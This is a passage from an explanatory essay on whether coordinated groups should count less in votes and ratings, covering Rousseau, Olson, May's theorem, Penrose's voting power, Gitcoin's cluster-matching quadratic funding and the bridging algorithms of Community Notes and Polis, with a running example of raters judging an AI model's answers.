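Jean-Jacques Rousseau thought that associations distort a vote. In *Whether the General Will Is Fallible*, a chapter of *The Social Contract* (1762), he imagined well-informed citizens who decide without communicating. Their many small differences cancel out, leaving the general will, which aims at the common interest. When citizens form associations, each member votes for what the association wants, so there are in effect only as many votes as there are associations. If one association outnumbers all the rest, its private interest determines the outcome.

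Rousseau was describing how he thought blocs behave, and he did not recommend giving each one a single vote. He wanted no associations at all or, failing that, as many as possible, kept roughly equal. Giving each association one vote would reward splitting, since the 300 patients could register as 30 clubs of ten and get 30 votes.

Tocqueville shared some of this concern. He wrote that members of political associations in Europe obeyed orders like soldiers, and that people who submitted their opinions to others had no claim to be free citizens. He thought American members kept their own judgment while working for a common aim. His standard depends on whether the patients still think for themselves, which we can't tell from their identical ratings.

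Olson's objection is about which groups form. Suppose a tariff would bring three firms $10 million each and cost 100 million consumers 50 cents each, or $50 million in total, and that a lobbying campaign costs $1 million. Any one of the firms would profit even if it paid for the whole campaign. No consumer would spend a dollar to save 50 cents, and every consumer would benefit from a campaign that others paid for. The consumers Truman expected to organize against an excessive tariff therefore have no individual reason to do so, and the tariff may pass even though it costs them more than the firms gain.

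According to Olson, large groups organize only when something compels people to join or when members get a private benefit that others don't, which he called a selective incentive. American farmers who joined a local Farm Bureau, for example, received technical publications and got first call on a government adviser. Counting an organization's members as supporters of its positions can therefore be misleading, because a farmer who joined for the publications may not care about the lobbying. This is less of a problem when members submit their own ratings.

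To show how uneven organization was, Olson used figures from the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider. Only about 15% of US veterans belonged to the American Legion, 6% of drivers to the American Automobile Association, and a negligible fraction of consumers to the National Consumers' League. The metal products industry alone, by contrast, had 421 trade associations, 153 of them with fewer than 20 members. Schattschneider wrote of the pluralists' heaven that its "heavenly chorus sings with a strong upper-class accent" (quoted in MDWiki's *Elmer Eric Schattschneider*). Olson, more cautiously, thought that single industries had too much power over matters that concerned only them, but that business as a whole had failed to stop welfare legislation and progressive taxation.

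Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tried to measure the imbalance in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They took 1,779 policy changes that pollsters asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002 and checked whether the government adopted each within four years. They compared the outcomes with the preferences of people at the middle of the income distribution, those of people near the top, and the positions of major interest groups. Once they accounted for the other two, the preferences of middle-income people had almost no effect. In a later summary on Election Law Blog, they wrote that less well-off Americans have "essentially no influence" over policy.

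Critics disputed the inference. Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, pointed out that wealthy and average citizens have highly correlated preferences, so it is hard to tell whose preferences had an effect. He argued that the method greatly underestimates average citizens' influence, and found that when the two groups disagreed, each got its way about equally often. Peter Enns argued that middle-income citizens often get what they want because the wealthy want it too. Gilens published replies to both, and called the kind of representation Enns described "democracy by coincidence." The evidence that organized and wealthy interests have extra influence is stronger than the evidence that everyone else has none.

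Even if Olson and Schattschneider are right, their arguments give little reason to discount people because many of them agree. The three firms have only three votes, and their advantage comes from money and persistence. A rule that detects large clusters of similar ratings would not flag them unless they paid for a campaign of apparent supporters. It would flag the patients' association, a trade union or the NAACP, which are large groups that organized despite the obstacles Olson described.

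Olson also noted that voting and signing petitions take so little effort that many people do them without weighing the benefit, and that the pluralist theory could be correct if voting were the only form of pressure. Rating an answer takes one click, so unorganized people can compete more easily in ratings than in lobbying, although somebody still has to notice that a question matters.

Olson's argument does support correcting for who takes part. Suppose that 3% of the model's users have the illness, but the association's members make up 30% of the raters. A pollster would reduce the patients' combined weight to 3%. If everyone else is divided like the 700 outsiders, A then gets about 42% and loses. This correction would be the same whether or not the patients had coordinated, and it would raise the weight of any underrepresented group. Somebody would still have to find out which raters are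 patients.

### Discounts and May's conditions

The mathematician Kenneth May gave a precise account of what makes a two-way vote fair in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision* (1952). He proposed four conditions:

- **Decisiveness:** the rule always produces a result, which may be a tie.
- **Anonymity:** the result stays the same if two voters exchange votes.
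- **Neutrality:** the rule treats the two alternatives alike, so if every voter switched sides, the result would switch too.
- **Positive responsiveness:** if A is tied or ahead, and one voter changes in A's favor while nobody else changes, A wins.

May proved that simple majority voting is the only rule that satisfies all four conditions. Any discount that can change the winner of a two-way vote therefore violates at least one of them.

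Anonymity is the egalitarian test described earlier, and a discount by membership fails it because the weight of a person's rating depends on whether she belongs to the group. When the 300 members' ratings count for half, A wins by 430 to 420. If 21 of the 280 outsiders who chose A then joined the association because they like its work, A's total would fall to 419.5 and B would win, even though nobody had changed a rating. Under this rule, A's supporters can help A by staying out of the association.

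Counting a group once also breaks positive responsiveness. Suppose an association's three members together cast one vote for whatever most of them want, while two of five outsiders choose A and three choose B. If two of the members choose A, the result is a 3–3 tie. If the third member then switches from B to A, positive responsiveness requires A to win, but the association still has one vote and the tie remains. A rule that gave each member a fixed weight of one half would meet this requirement, because the third member's switch would always change the totals.

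A designer could try to avoid membership lists by discounting identical ratings on a question. If each distinct rating counted once, every contested question would end in a 1–1 tie, however many people chose each side. If each side counted for the square root of its number of supporters, A's 580 would still beat B's 420. On a single two-way question, any rule that ignores who the voters are and treats A and B alike either keeps the majority's choice or breaks one of the other two conditions.

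A discount computed from people's answers to many questions satisfies anonymity only in a weaker sense. If two people swap their answers to one question, its result may change, because their other answers determine how much each of them counts.

The conditions of May's theorem do not settle whether interest groups should count at their full numbers. Shareholder voting breaks anonymity, but few people object, because shareholders have unequal stakes. The theorem concerns real voters, so a designer who removes fabricated accounts before counting breaks none of its conditions. A designer who discounts real people should still be able to say which condition the rule gives up, and why.

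### How often a bloc decides the result

Another way to judge equality is by how often a voter or a bloc changes the outcome. The British geneticist Lionel Penrose studied this in *The Elementary Statistics of Majority Voting* (1946).

Suppose a million people vote by tossing fair coins, while a bloc of 1,000 votes together. Count each vote for A as +1 and each vote for B as −1, so that the sum of the coin-toss votes is A's lead among them. Each of these votes has mean 0 and variance 1, so the sum has variance 1,000,000 and a standard deviation of 1,000. The bloc decides the result whenever either side leads by less than 1,000, or one standard deviation. Since the sum is very close to normally distributed, this happens about 68% of the time. In half of the remaining cases the other voters favor the bloc's side anyway, so the bloc gets its way about 84% of the time, although it casts only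 about 0.1% of the votes. A bloc of 2,000 would decide the result about 95% of the time.

Counting a bloc at its full numbers is not obviously unfair. If a million other people vote by tossing coins, a single voter decides the result only when they tie, about once in 1,250 votes. A bloc of 1,000 people is about 860 times as likely to decide the result, so it has slightly less power per member than a lone voter.

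Joining the bloc gives an individual more influence over the result. Suppose the members choose the bloc's side by majority vote and, like the outsiders, each vote by tossing a coin. Each member swings the bloc about 2.5% of the time, and the bloc swings the result 68% of the time. A member therefore changes the final result in about 1.7% of votes, more than 20 times as often as someone voting alone. An outsider's chance of deciding the result falls from about 1 in 1,250 to about 1 in 2,070.

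Penrose's remedy, proposed for nations in a world assembly, makes a bloc's weight proportional to the square root of its membership, so a bloc with four times as many people gets twice the weight. Applied literally to the association, this would give the 300 members a combined weight of about 17, and A would lose by 297 to 420. The reasoning depends on the members being evenly divided in private. If they really all want A, the result from Barberà and Jackson described earlier supports full weight instead.

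In *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (2004), Andrew Gelman, Jonathan Katz and Joseph Bafumi rejected the assumption that people vote as if tossing coins. If a million people voted that way, each side's share would fall between 49.9% and 50.1% about 95% of the time, and large elections are rarely that close. Using American and European election data, they found that the chance of one vote being decisive is roughly inversely proportional to the number of voters, so it falls much faster than under the square-root rule Penrose derived. They concluded that weights proportional to population are basically fair.

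Suppose A's share among the million averages 50%, with a standard deviation of five percentage points. A's lead then has a standard deviation of 100,000 votes, and the bloc of 1,000 decides the result about 0.8% of the time, down from 68%. Doubling the bloc's size roughly doubles its chance of deciding the result, so its power is roughly proportional to its size.

Dan Felsenthal and Moshé Machover, who defend power indices, reply that an index should be used to evaluate a voting rule before anyone knows what the voters want. That approach is reasonable for designing a constitution, but a company with a record of past ratings has little need to treat each vote as a coin toss. The choice of model also matters less for the patients' association, because 300 people among 1,000 would decide most questions under either model.

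### Helping weak groups organize

If some interests have more influence because others are unorganized, a government can help the others catch up without giving the strong groups less weight. Joshua Cohen and Joel Rogers proposed this in *Secondary Associations and Democratic Governance* (1992). They argue that a society's laws partly determine which groups it has, so public policy can change which interests get organized. They would use public support to encourage organizations for people who lack them, and give groups a part in governing areas such as workplace safety, on condition that they answer to their members.

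Olson's history of American farm lobbies includes an early, largely accidental example. Farmers were the largest group in the population for much of the country's early history, but they had no lasting lobby before the Civil War, and most farm organizations formed after it soon collapsed. In 1914 Congress began sharing the cost of county agents, who taught farmers better methods, but many states would fund an agent only in counties where farmers had formed an association. These associations became the Farm Bureaus, which joined in 1919 to form the American Farm Bureau Federation. It grew into the country's largest farm organization.

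The example also shows how a sponsored group can depend on its sponsor. County agents often had to keep their local Farm Bureau going or lose their jobs, so the number of bureaus was poor evidence of what farmers wanted. Officials who choose which groups to support also face the problem Madison raised about legislators, who judge disputes to which they are parties.

A balance between groups would not guarantee good decisions either. Olson pointed out that even if lobbying were perfectly fair to every group, each industry might win a policy that favored it, and the economy could then become so inefficient that every group ended up worse off than if none had succeeded.

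## Gitcoin's formula that pays less for support from one group

A funder can help weakly organized interests without choosing which ones to sponsor. It can let people donate to the projects they like, then add money to those that many people support. Quadratic funding divides this subsidy in a way that rewards a project more for its number of donors than for the size of their gifts. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, published the rule with Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl in *A flexible design for funding public goods* (2019). Gitcoin, a crowdfunding platform, used it to fund open-source software and other public goods. In late 2023, Gitcoin introduced a version that pays less when a project's donors appear to belong to one group.

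### How quadratic funding works

If n donors give a project the amounts c₁ to cₙ, its total funding is

F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)².

A project that receives $100 from one donor gets no subsidy. A project that receives $1 from each of a hundred donors ends up with $10,000, of which $9,900 is subsidy.

*Fair Decisions through Plurality* (Miller, Weyl and Kanich, 2025) describes Gitcoin rounds that usually divided a pool of $50,000 to $200,000 among projects that organizers had vetted. Gitcoin used the formula to calculate a subsidy for each project, then scaled all the subsidies to fit the pool, so a larger share for one project left less money for the others.

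The square roots are there to solve the problem Olson described, in which each consumer gains too little from a campaign to pay for it. Suppose donor i gets a benefit worth uᵢ(F) dollars when the project's funding is F. If the donor gives one more dollar, F rises by (√c₁ + … + √cₙ)/√cᵢ dollars, so small donors get the most leverage. A donor who cares only about their own benefit keeps giving until

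uᵢ′(F) = √cᵢ / (√c₁ + … + √cₙ),

where uᵢ′(F) is what the last dollar of funding is worth to that donor. The right-hand sides add up to 1 across all donors. The last dollar of funding is therefore worth exactly one dollar to everyone combined, which is the point at which a project has the right amount of money.

### Why donors who care about each other get too much

This argument fails if donors also care about each other's benefits. Miller and colleagues add a sympathy coefficient for each pair of people, which is the value one of them places on a dollar of benefit to the other. Donors then give more, and stop when their personal and sympathetic benefits from the last dollar add up to 1. The personal benefits alone add up to less than 1, so the project has received too much. The paper's first theorem is that a single positive coefficient toward someone who benefits from the project is enough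 to cause overfunding.

For example, suppose ten donors each get a benefit of 10 × ln F dollars from a project that receives F dollars. The best amount of funding is $100, and selfish donors reach it by giving $1 each. If each donor values every other donor's benefit at a tenth of their own, they each give $1.90 and the project gets $190. The last dollar is worth only 53 cents to the ten donors combined.

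Whether this is an overpayment depends on which benefits are counted. Miller and colleagues count only personal benefits, a common choice in economics that avoids counting the same benefit twice. If a donor's pleasure in helping a friend also counted, $190 would be exactly the right amount.

Sympathy does more damage when projects compete for one pool. In an example from the paper, one project benefits two people and another benefits only one, but that person has many friends who donate on their behalf. Suppose there are 97 friends and everybody gives $1. The first project has two donors and a calculated subsidy of $2, while the second has 98 donors and a calculated subsidy of $9,506. If a $100,000 pool is divided in proportion to these subsidies, the first project gets about $21, even though it benefits twice as many people.

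Miller and colleagues interviewed eight volunteers who had managed rounds at Gitcoin, and six complained that quadratic funding rewarded the most popular projects too heavily. One manager said that a project with many friends in the industry could "farm" the formula by getting the same supporters to donate in every round. Another thought donors had no time to read all the descriptions and chose names they remembered. This manager had also seen loud projects lose support when they failed to deliver.

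### Buterin's discount for pairs of donors

Multiplying out the square shows that the subsidy is a sum over pairs of donors. Each pair adds 2√(cᵢcⱼ), so four donors who give $1 each form six pairs and earn their project a $12 subsidy. Buterin realized that a funder could discount each pair separately.

Buterin (2019), in *Pairwise coordination subsidies*, was trying to stop a simple fraud. Two people give a large sum to a fake project, collect an equally large subsidy and split the money. Under quadratic funding they can take nearly the whole pool if they put in enough. Buterin's remedy multiplies each pair's share of the subsidy by

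M / (M + T),

where T is the sum of √(cᵢcⱼ) over all the projects that both people supported, and M is a number that the funder chooses. With M set at $1, four donors who give $1 each to the same project earn $6 instead of $12. If they give $10,000 each, they earn just under $12 instead of $120,000.

A group of k people can earn at most k(k − 1)M, however much they donate. This limit still grows quickly with the number of accounts. With M at $1, 300 accounts could earn up to $89,700, so the discount does little against somebody who can easily create fake accounts. Buterin accepted that the system would need identity checks, and suggested a lower M for accounts that had passed weaker ones.

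A reader in the same forum thread pointed out another way around the discount. Two conspirators could each persuade strangers to support a fake project, without donating to the same one themselves. Buterin agreed, and doubted that any funding rule could distinguish a project that benefits many people from one that they have been tricked into thinking benefits them. He suggested refunding part of each donation years later, depending on how many people still approved of the project.

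### From pairs of people to pairs of groups

Joel Miller, Weyl and Leon Erichsen applied the discount to groups instead of pairs in *Beyond Collusion Resistance* (2022). Gitcoin later illustrated the idea with a company that tells four employees to donate to a project that benefits the company. Identity checks don't catch this because the employees are four real people. Under cluster matching, the funder adds their donations together before taking the square root, so they count as one donor who gave four times as much.

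This rule doesn't require anyone to decide whether the employees did something wrong. Gitcoin called the line between bad collusion and healthy cooperation "fuzzy and pointless since they have the same effect." The rule avoids accusing people, but it also discounts a patients' association as much as a company giving orders to its staff.

The connection-oriented version, CO-QF, combines clusters with a comparison between every two of them. Gitcoin calls it COCM, for connection-oriented cluster matching. Each donor belongs to one or more groups, with weights that add up to 1, so joining more groups does not add influence. The subsidy for a project starts at zero, and the funder then does the following for every ordered pair of groups, g and h:

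1. Set aside anyone who belongs to both groups.
2. Add up what the remaining members of g gave to the project, multiplying each gift by the donor's weight in g.
3. Do the same for the remaining members of h, using their weights in h.
4. Multiply the two sums, take the square root and add the result to the subsidy.

Comparing a group with itself adds nothing, because step 1 removes everyone. With four donors who give 1 unit each and belong to one group each, the results are:

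| How the donors are grouped | Calculation | Subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Four separate groups | 12 ordered pairs × √(1 × 1) | 12 |
| Two groups of two | 2 ordered pairs × √(2 × 2) | 4 |
| A group of three and a group of one | 2 ordered pairs × √(3 × 1) | 3.46 |
| One group of four | No other group to compare | 0 |

The first row is the same as ordinary quadratic funding. In the last row, the project keeps the 4 units that its donors gave but receives no matching funds.

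A large group that has outside support keeps some of its influence. Suppose the 300 members of the patients' association and 100 unconnected people each give $1 to a project. Ordinary quadratic funding produces a subsidy of $159,600. If the association is treated as one group and every other donor as separate, CO-QF produces about $13,364, of which $3,464 comes from comparing the association with outsiders. In each comparison, the association counts as about 17 ordinary donors, as it would under Penrose's square-root rule.

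### How Gitcoin found the groups

Gitcoin's first attempt at CO-QF used a harsher formula. Miller and colleagues wanted to guarantee that if everyone in a group gave more, the subsidy would grow only with the square root of the increase. So when comparing two groups, they took an extra square root of a donation if its donor belonged to the other group or shared any group with one of its members. In practice, groups often overlapped so much that they took the extra square root of every donation. If one project's donors gave 100 times as much as another's, and the two sets of donors belonged to the same groups, the first project's subsidy would be only ten times as large.

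The results were so even that staff, round managers and grantees worried that nothing was singling out the good projects. Miller and colleagues learned this from casual conversations and did no interviews about that version. They replaced that version with the four-step procedure above, which doesn't provide the guarantee.

Gitcoin also had trouble finding out who belonged to which group. It first looked at public blockchain records in which people document the events they have attended or the organizations they belong to. Unlike the membership list Alabama demanded, these records were voluntary, and only about 20% of donors had published any.

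Gitcoin then tried putting donors in the same group if they had supported exactly the same set of projects. This was easy to exploit. Suppose four conspirators each give $99 to a favored project and $1 to another project that none of the others support. The formula puts them in four separate groups, so the favored project receives the full quadratic subsidy of $1,188. In a round with ten projects, 512 combinations include the favored one, so 512 people could each have a group to themselves. Joel Miller (2023), in *Q.E.D. Program Update Two*, had told a questioner that this kind of grouping only really works if people do not know about it in advance, or if the funder isn't worried about strategic behavior.

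The method that Gitcoin kept treats each project's donors as a group. A person's weight in each group is the share of their total donations that went to that project. The conspirators' $1 gifts now give them a weight of one hundredth in their separate groups, and the subsidy falls from $1,188 to about $12. They could look more different from one another, and get half the ordinary quadratic subsidy, by giving half their money to the other projects, but they don't care about those projects.

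Under this choice of groups, a donation from someone who gives to only one project adds nothing to that project's subsidy. The donor belongs only to that project's group, which includes all its other donors, so the formula has no donor outside the group to compare them with. A project also gets no subsidy if all its donors gave to an identical set of projects. Three hundred patients who donate only to a patients' project would earn it no subsidy, even if they had never heard of each other.

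### Quadratic voting with the same discount

In quadratic voting, people spend a budget of credits on the issues they care about, and v credits buy √v votes. One vote costs one credit, two votes cost four, and three cost nine. The number of votes for an option is the square root of what quadratic funding would pay if the credits were donations. Miller and colleagues propose using the CO-QF amount instead, so that the votes equal

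√(CO-QF subsidy + credits spent).

Four people who spend one credit each cast four votes if they are in separate groups, about 2.8 if they form two pairs, and two if they all belong to one group.

In the example of the AI raters, suppose each of the 1,000 people spends one credit, and the formula treats the association as one group and everyone else as individuals. Answer A then gets 297 votes and loses to B's 420, although 580 people chose A. If everyone else still spent one credit, the association's members could win by spending more than about 65 each. Under ordinary quadratic voting, one credit each would have been enough.

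This discount is easier to defend for a subsidy than for a vote. A project that loses its subsidy keeps its donations and can look for other funders, but the patients have to live with answer B. The funding model also applies the discount because sympathy makes donors ask for more than the project is personally worth to them, whereas three hundred patients who want A for themselves aren't exaggerating.

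### What the rounds, interviews and simulations found

Gitcoin let the managers of each round choose between quadratic funding, CO-QF and a weighted average of the two. They chose CO-QF or a weighted average in 32 of the 38 rounds after late 2023, and those 32 rounds distributed around $4 million of the roughly $4.5 million total. The paper's abstract gives CO-QF's adoption rate as 89% of Gitcoin's rounds, but 32 out of 38 is 84%. The 89% figure matches the share of the money. Both percentages include rounds that used a weighted average.

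These choices show that managers liked the formula, but not that better projects got the money. All eight interviewees thought it distributed funds better than quadratic funding, and five said it gave a clearer signal of which projects would benefit the community. Miller and colleagues deliberately left out donors and grantees, who might favor whichever formula paid their own projects more, so the interviews include no direct accounts from people whose projects lost money.

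Half of the managers worried that CO-QF gave people less reason to take part. One said that under the old formula, a $1 donation might bring a project $100, which gave donors a reason to give and grantees a reason to recruit them. Under the new one, grantees found that more donors did not always mean more money. Two other managers thought the new formula would encourage people to look beyond their favorite project. Miller and colleagues concluded that the incentive to advertise had been both distorting the results and building the community, which is why Gitcoin kept the older formula as an option.

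Miller's 2023 post reports an earlier test on real data. Gitcoin had held a vote on which funding rounds should get extra support, and Miller recalculated the result with several formulas. He then measured how far each result was from the share of donations each round later attracted. The distance was 0.44 for quadratic funding, 0.42 for Buterin's pairwise discount, 0.38 for simple cluster matching and about 0.42 for the connection-oriented version. The differences are small, and the benchmark was popularity with donors, which the discount was meant to make less important.

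Miller and colleagues tested whether the formula increases welfare, defined as everyone's personal benefit minus the cost, by simulating 25 people in five groups of five who donate to a single project. They varied how much people cared about others, whether they cared only about their own group, and how similar the members of a group were in what they wanted. They ran 50 trials for each setting and calculated the donations at which nobody would gain by changing their own. CO-QF came closer to the best possible welfare than quadratic funding or plain donations at every level of sympathy they tried, even when people cared equally about everyone and their groups were therefore no guide to who cared about whom.

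The simulations show that CO-QF reduces overpayment, but they do not test the complaint that popular projects take money from others, because the simulated funder has unlimited money and only one project to support. Miller and colleagues also write that CO-QF does at least as well as quadratic funding in the setting quadratic funding was designed for, where nobody has any sympathy for anyone else. Quadratic funding is already optimal in that setting, so CO-QF can at most match it. The lowest level of sympathy they tested was slightly above zero, so they did not test that exact setting.

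Miller and colleagues evaluated their own design. They disclose that one of them worked part-time for Gitcoin while developing the current formula and doing parts of the research. Weyl, a co-author, is one of the inventors of quadratic funding.

### People who reach the same conclusion independently

P7, one of the managers who preferred CO-QF, also described its main fault. Some donors watch which projects deliver, round after round, and independently settle on the same ones. P7 said this had already happened, and that "people who come to that conclusion start getting penalized."

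A participant in the 2019 thread had raised a similar objection to Buterin's discount. If many unconnected people cared about climate change and supported every climate project, the formula would treat them as coordinated, and the participant expected their votes to become meaningless over time. Buterin replied that the discount doesn't build up over time because the formula starts afresh in each round. The formula also discounts a pair of donors no more for spreading $10 over ten climate projects than for giving it all to one. But he conceded that his discount penalizes genuinely strong preferences more than ordinary quadratic funding does.

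Buterin argued that this is often desirable. Close-knit groups can already raise money through social pressure or, for towns and countries, taxes, so they need the subsidy less. He would rather spend it on cooperation between people who don't normally cooperate, which is similar to the aim of bridging systems such as Community Notes. He also expected climate projects to do well, because they attract people from very different backgrounds.

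The first argument is reasonable for the company and its four employees, and perhaps for the patients' association. It does not apply to P7's donors or to climate donors who have never met, since they have no social pressure or taxes to rely on. They are more like Olson's unorganized consumers, whom quadratic funding was supposed to help. The argument about different backgrounds works only if the system has data on people's backgrounds. Gitcoin's version uses only data on where people donated, so it treats people who donate only to climate projects as alike, however different they are otherwise.

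Another participant thought the answer depended on whether the funder was using voters "as pain sensors or as decision makers." If donors are judging which projects are good, they may provide far fewer independent judgments than there are donors. But in the theory behind quadratic funding, a donation shows how much the donor benefits, so a second person who benefits in the same way still adds to the total benefit.

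By Miller and colleagues' standard, discounting independent donors is therefore a mistake, and it can be costly. If the ten donors from the earlier example are selfish, quadratic funding gives their project the ideal $100. But if the system puts them all in one group, they get no subsidy, and each has a reason to give only until the project has $10 in total, the amount one person acting alone would give. The net benefit to the ten falls from about $360 to $220. It fell only to $335 when they cared about each other and quadratic funding overpaid them.

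Putting all ten in one group would be too harsh even if they did care about each other that much, since the project would then get $19. The simulations don't include a case this extreme because there are always five groups to compare. Miller and colleagues attribute P7's problem to the way Gitcoin builds groups from donations. They suggest that a company could use its departments instead, and a city its neighborhoods or tax brackets. The formula would then not discount support from people in different departments, even if they agreed on every project, but it would discount support from people in the same department, even if they had decided independently.

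### Where the formula was in use in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 CO-QF was Gitcoin's default, although some organizers combined it with other methods. *AI ImpactQF + Regen Coordination Global GG23 Retrospective* describes a round that allocated half of its matching money by the formula and also used reviewers' scores of each project's impact. The organizers were trying to correct the same tendency toward a popularity contest.

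In October 2025 Gitcoin had another platform, Giveth, run two rounds using CO-QF, with a combined pool of $300,000. According to *GG24 OSS Quadratic Funding Results* (2025), the projects DeVouch and Human Passport each received $10,000, the maximum in the larger round. The published amounts per donor imply that DeVouch had about 29 donors and Human Passport about 604.

A founder of Recon, a software project in the same round, asked why it ranked fifth in donations and 13th in number of donors but only 28th in matching money. An organizer replied that only nine donations to Recon, worth about $150, had been eligible for matching. Four of the nine came from people who had donated to nothing else, and the formula greatly reduces the effect of such donations. The eligibility rules, which included identity checks and a minimum donation, probably cost Recon more than the discount did. The founder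 had spent considerable time on promotion and could learn this only by asking.

The number of donors fell from 28,190 in Gitcoin's late 2024 rounds to 9,991 in April 2025 and 1,286 that October. The worried managers had predicted this, but *GG24 OSS QF on Giveth Retrospective* gives other explanations, including the move to Giveth, a weak market and donor fatigue. The number of eligible projects also fell, from 496 to 64. Gitcoin had introduced CO-QF about a year before the first of these rounds, so the timing does not suggest that the formula was the main cause.

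Gitcoin wound down its grants program in 2026. In *Q1 2026 Budget Report*, MathildaDV (2026) announced a replacement built around monthly campaigns. *Gitcoin d/acc 2026 Funding Initiative*, the plan for this replacement, called for curated projects, which might be selected by an internal committee, a council of experts, or a vote combined with an expert filter. By July, Gitcoin had changed direction again, toward an app that helps people find local businesses and events. In a budget request that passed a vote, Gitcoin (2026) said it would still offer tools such as quadratic funding to people outside the blockchain industry. It also planned a funding round for October 2026 but did not name a formula.

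Giveth continued to use CO-QF. From April 23 to May 14, 2026, the formula helped divide 637 ether, Ethereum's currency, among 134 security projects. EtherWorld's *Ethereum Security QF Round Closes With Record 637 ETH Matching Pool* (2026) reports that 3,934 people donated and that the organizers gave holders of a security expert's badge four times the usual weight in the matching calculation. EtherWorld, a media partner of Giveth, credited the formula with making the distribution more trustworthy. The organizers also removed suspected fake accounts, capped each project's share and guaranteed every project a minimum, so the results don't show the effect of the discount alone. A public dashboard, announced in Giveth's *A Month Focused on Ethereum Security*, lets anyone change the settings and see which projects would have gained or lost.

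## Community Notes and Polis, which reward agreement between opposing groups

Gitcoin's formula pays less for support from donors who appear similar. Bridging goes further and ranks an item by its support among people who usually disagree. Community Notes, the best-known example, lets volunteers on X (formerly Twitter) propose short notes that add context to misleading posts. Other volunteers rate each note Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful. According to X's help page, a note appears publicly if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it helpful.

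Community Notes began in January 2021, and at first a simple majority decided which notes appeared. Bridging replaced majority rule in March 2022. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) analyzed contributors' ratings and concluded that the switch reduced polarization. Meta, TikTok and Google have since introduced similar systems.

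### How Community Notes scores a note

A Helpful rating counts as 1, Somewhat Helpful as 0.5 and Not Helpful as 0. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, a paper by Stanford researchers and members of X's own team, give the equation that predicts how person u will rate note n:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the general level of ratings on the platform, iᵤ is the rater's leniency, and iₙ is the note's quality. The rater's viewpoint fᵤ and the note's viewpoint fₙ are single numbers that can be positive or negative, so their product is positive when the viewpoints match.

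The model uses only the ratings, with no data on who is on the left or the right. Fitting it means finding the values that minimize the squared prediction errors plus a penalty for large values. People who tend to rate the same notes alike get similar values of fᵤ, which Selvam and colleagues say typically corresponds to political orientation.

Only iₙ counts toward publication, and it must exceed 0.40. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* that fₙ must also lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and that the penalty on quality is five times the penalty on viewpoint (0.15 against 0.03). When either could explain a note's support, the model therefore tends to attribute that support to viewpoint.

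Suppose that μ is 0.17, that every rater is averagely lenient (iᵤ = 0), and that raters have a viewpoint of either 0.5 or −0.5. With those penalties, the model gives three notes the following scores:

| Who rates the note, and how | Quality iₙ | Viewpoint fₙ | Appears? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers from both sides, all Helpful | 0.72 | 0 | Yes |
| Only people at 0.5, all Helpful | 0.35 | 0.86 | No |
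| Equal numbers, Helpful from 0.5 and Not Helpful from −0.5 | 0.29 | 0.89 | No |

The note in the middle row has no opponents, but the model attributes much of its support to a shared viewpoint. Its iₙ would stay below 0.40 no matter how many more people at 0.5 rated it Helpful. A mildly one-sided group could still get a note through on this score alone, since a note rated only by people at 0.2 would reach 0.61. X would stop that note with a separate rule that requires at least four Helpful ratings from people on each side of zero.

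Agreement across a divide is good evidence if people are more willing to accept claims that suit their own side. Suppose a note corrects a right-wing politician. Left-wing raters call it Helpful 90% of the time if it is accurate and 80% if it isn't, while for right-wing raters the figures are 50% and 10%. A reader who starts out 50% confident that the note is accurate should be 53% confident after one Helpful rating from the left, but 83% confident after one from the right.

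### How Polis scores a statement

Polis is a tool for large online consultations. Participants write short statements and vote on each other's, choosing "agree," "disagree" or "pass." The software then sorts people into opinion groups according to how they voted. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, a page by the organization behind Polis, explains how it scores each statement. For every group, it estimates the probability that a random member agrees as

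(agreements + 1) / (votes + 2),

and then multiplies the estimates for all the groups together. The added 1 and 2 set the estimate at one half when nobody in a group has voted.

Suppose everyone votes, and a statement is supported by all 90 people in one group and none of the 10 in another. It scores 91/92 × 1/12, or 0.08. A statement supported by 35 people in each of two groups of 50 scores 36/52 × 36/52, or 0.48, even though it has 70 supporters rather than 90.

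The Computational Democracy Project intends this result because it wants to prevent a "tyranny of the majority." It says that even one small group united in opposition can keep a statement from scoring highly.

Bridging therefore treats a united minority very differently than a discount does. In the example of the AI raters, 300 patients and 280 of the 700 other people choose answer A. If Polis put the patients in one group and everyone else in another, A would score 0.40 and B only 0.002, because no patient chose B. A lost when the association was counted once, but here the association's unanimity would make A win.

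The patients could not have imposed A by themselves, though. If only 5% of the others had supported it, A would have scored about 0.05. Each group can block what the other wants, and when both do, the existing arrangement usually stays. That suits people who are content with it better than a minority that needs it to change.

### Which disagreement counts

A Polis score depends on how the software divides participants into groups. The statement that 90 people supported and 10 opposed would have scored 0.78 instead of 0.08 if the software had made two groups of 50, with 45 supporters in each. The Computational Democracy Project acknowledges that the score can vary a lot with the choice of groups, and says on its page *Opinion Group* that there is no one "right way" to detect them.

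Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026), in *The Structure of Bridging*, object to relying on any single division of the participants. They also show that multiplying the groups' approval rates can reward lopsided support. In their example, two groups contain 70% and 30% of the participants, and 60% of all participants approve of a statement. If 60% of each group approve, the product is 0.36. It rises to 0.43 if everyone in the smaller group approves but only 43% of the larger group does. Remesh, another consultation platform, uses the lowest approval rate in any group instead of the product, so it scores even support higher.

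Blair and colleagues propose dividing the participants by their votes on each statement. To score statement X, they measure its support among people who approve of statement Y and among people who don't, repeat this for every other statement, and average the results. In one version, each pair of people who approve of X adds to its score in proportion to how often the two disagree about other statements. On real Polis data, these scores changed less than Polis's own when votes were missing.

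Averaging leaves the designer some influence, because the divisions still depend on which statements people submit. If forty statements are about gun control and two are about illness, support that crosses the divide over guns counts for much more than support that crosses the divide over illness.

Community Notes gives each person one viewpoint number. In Selvam and colleagues' experience, this works because the number captures the main axis of disagreement. They considered giving each person several numbers but warn that the model might then reward agreement between people who differ only in their taste for a certain tone or sense of humor.

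A model that describes each rater's viewpoint with one number misses shared interests that have little to do with politics. If the patients' association has left-wing and right-wing members, and all of them rate a note about their illness as Helpful, the model counts this as agreement between opponents and gives the note a high quality score. Gitcoin's formula would discount the same people if they had all donated to the same projects.

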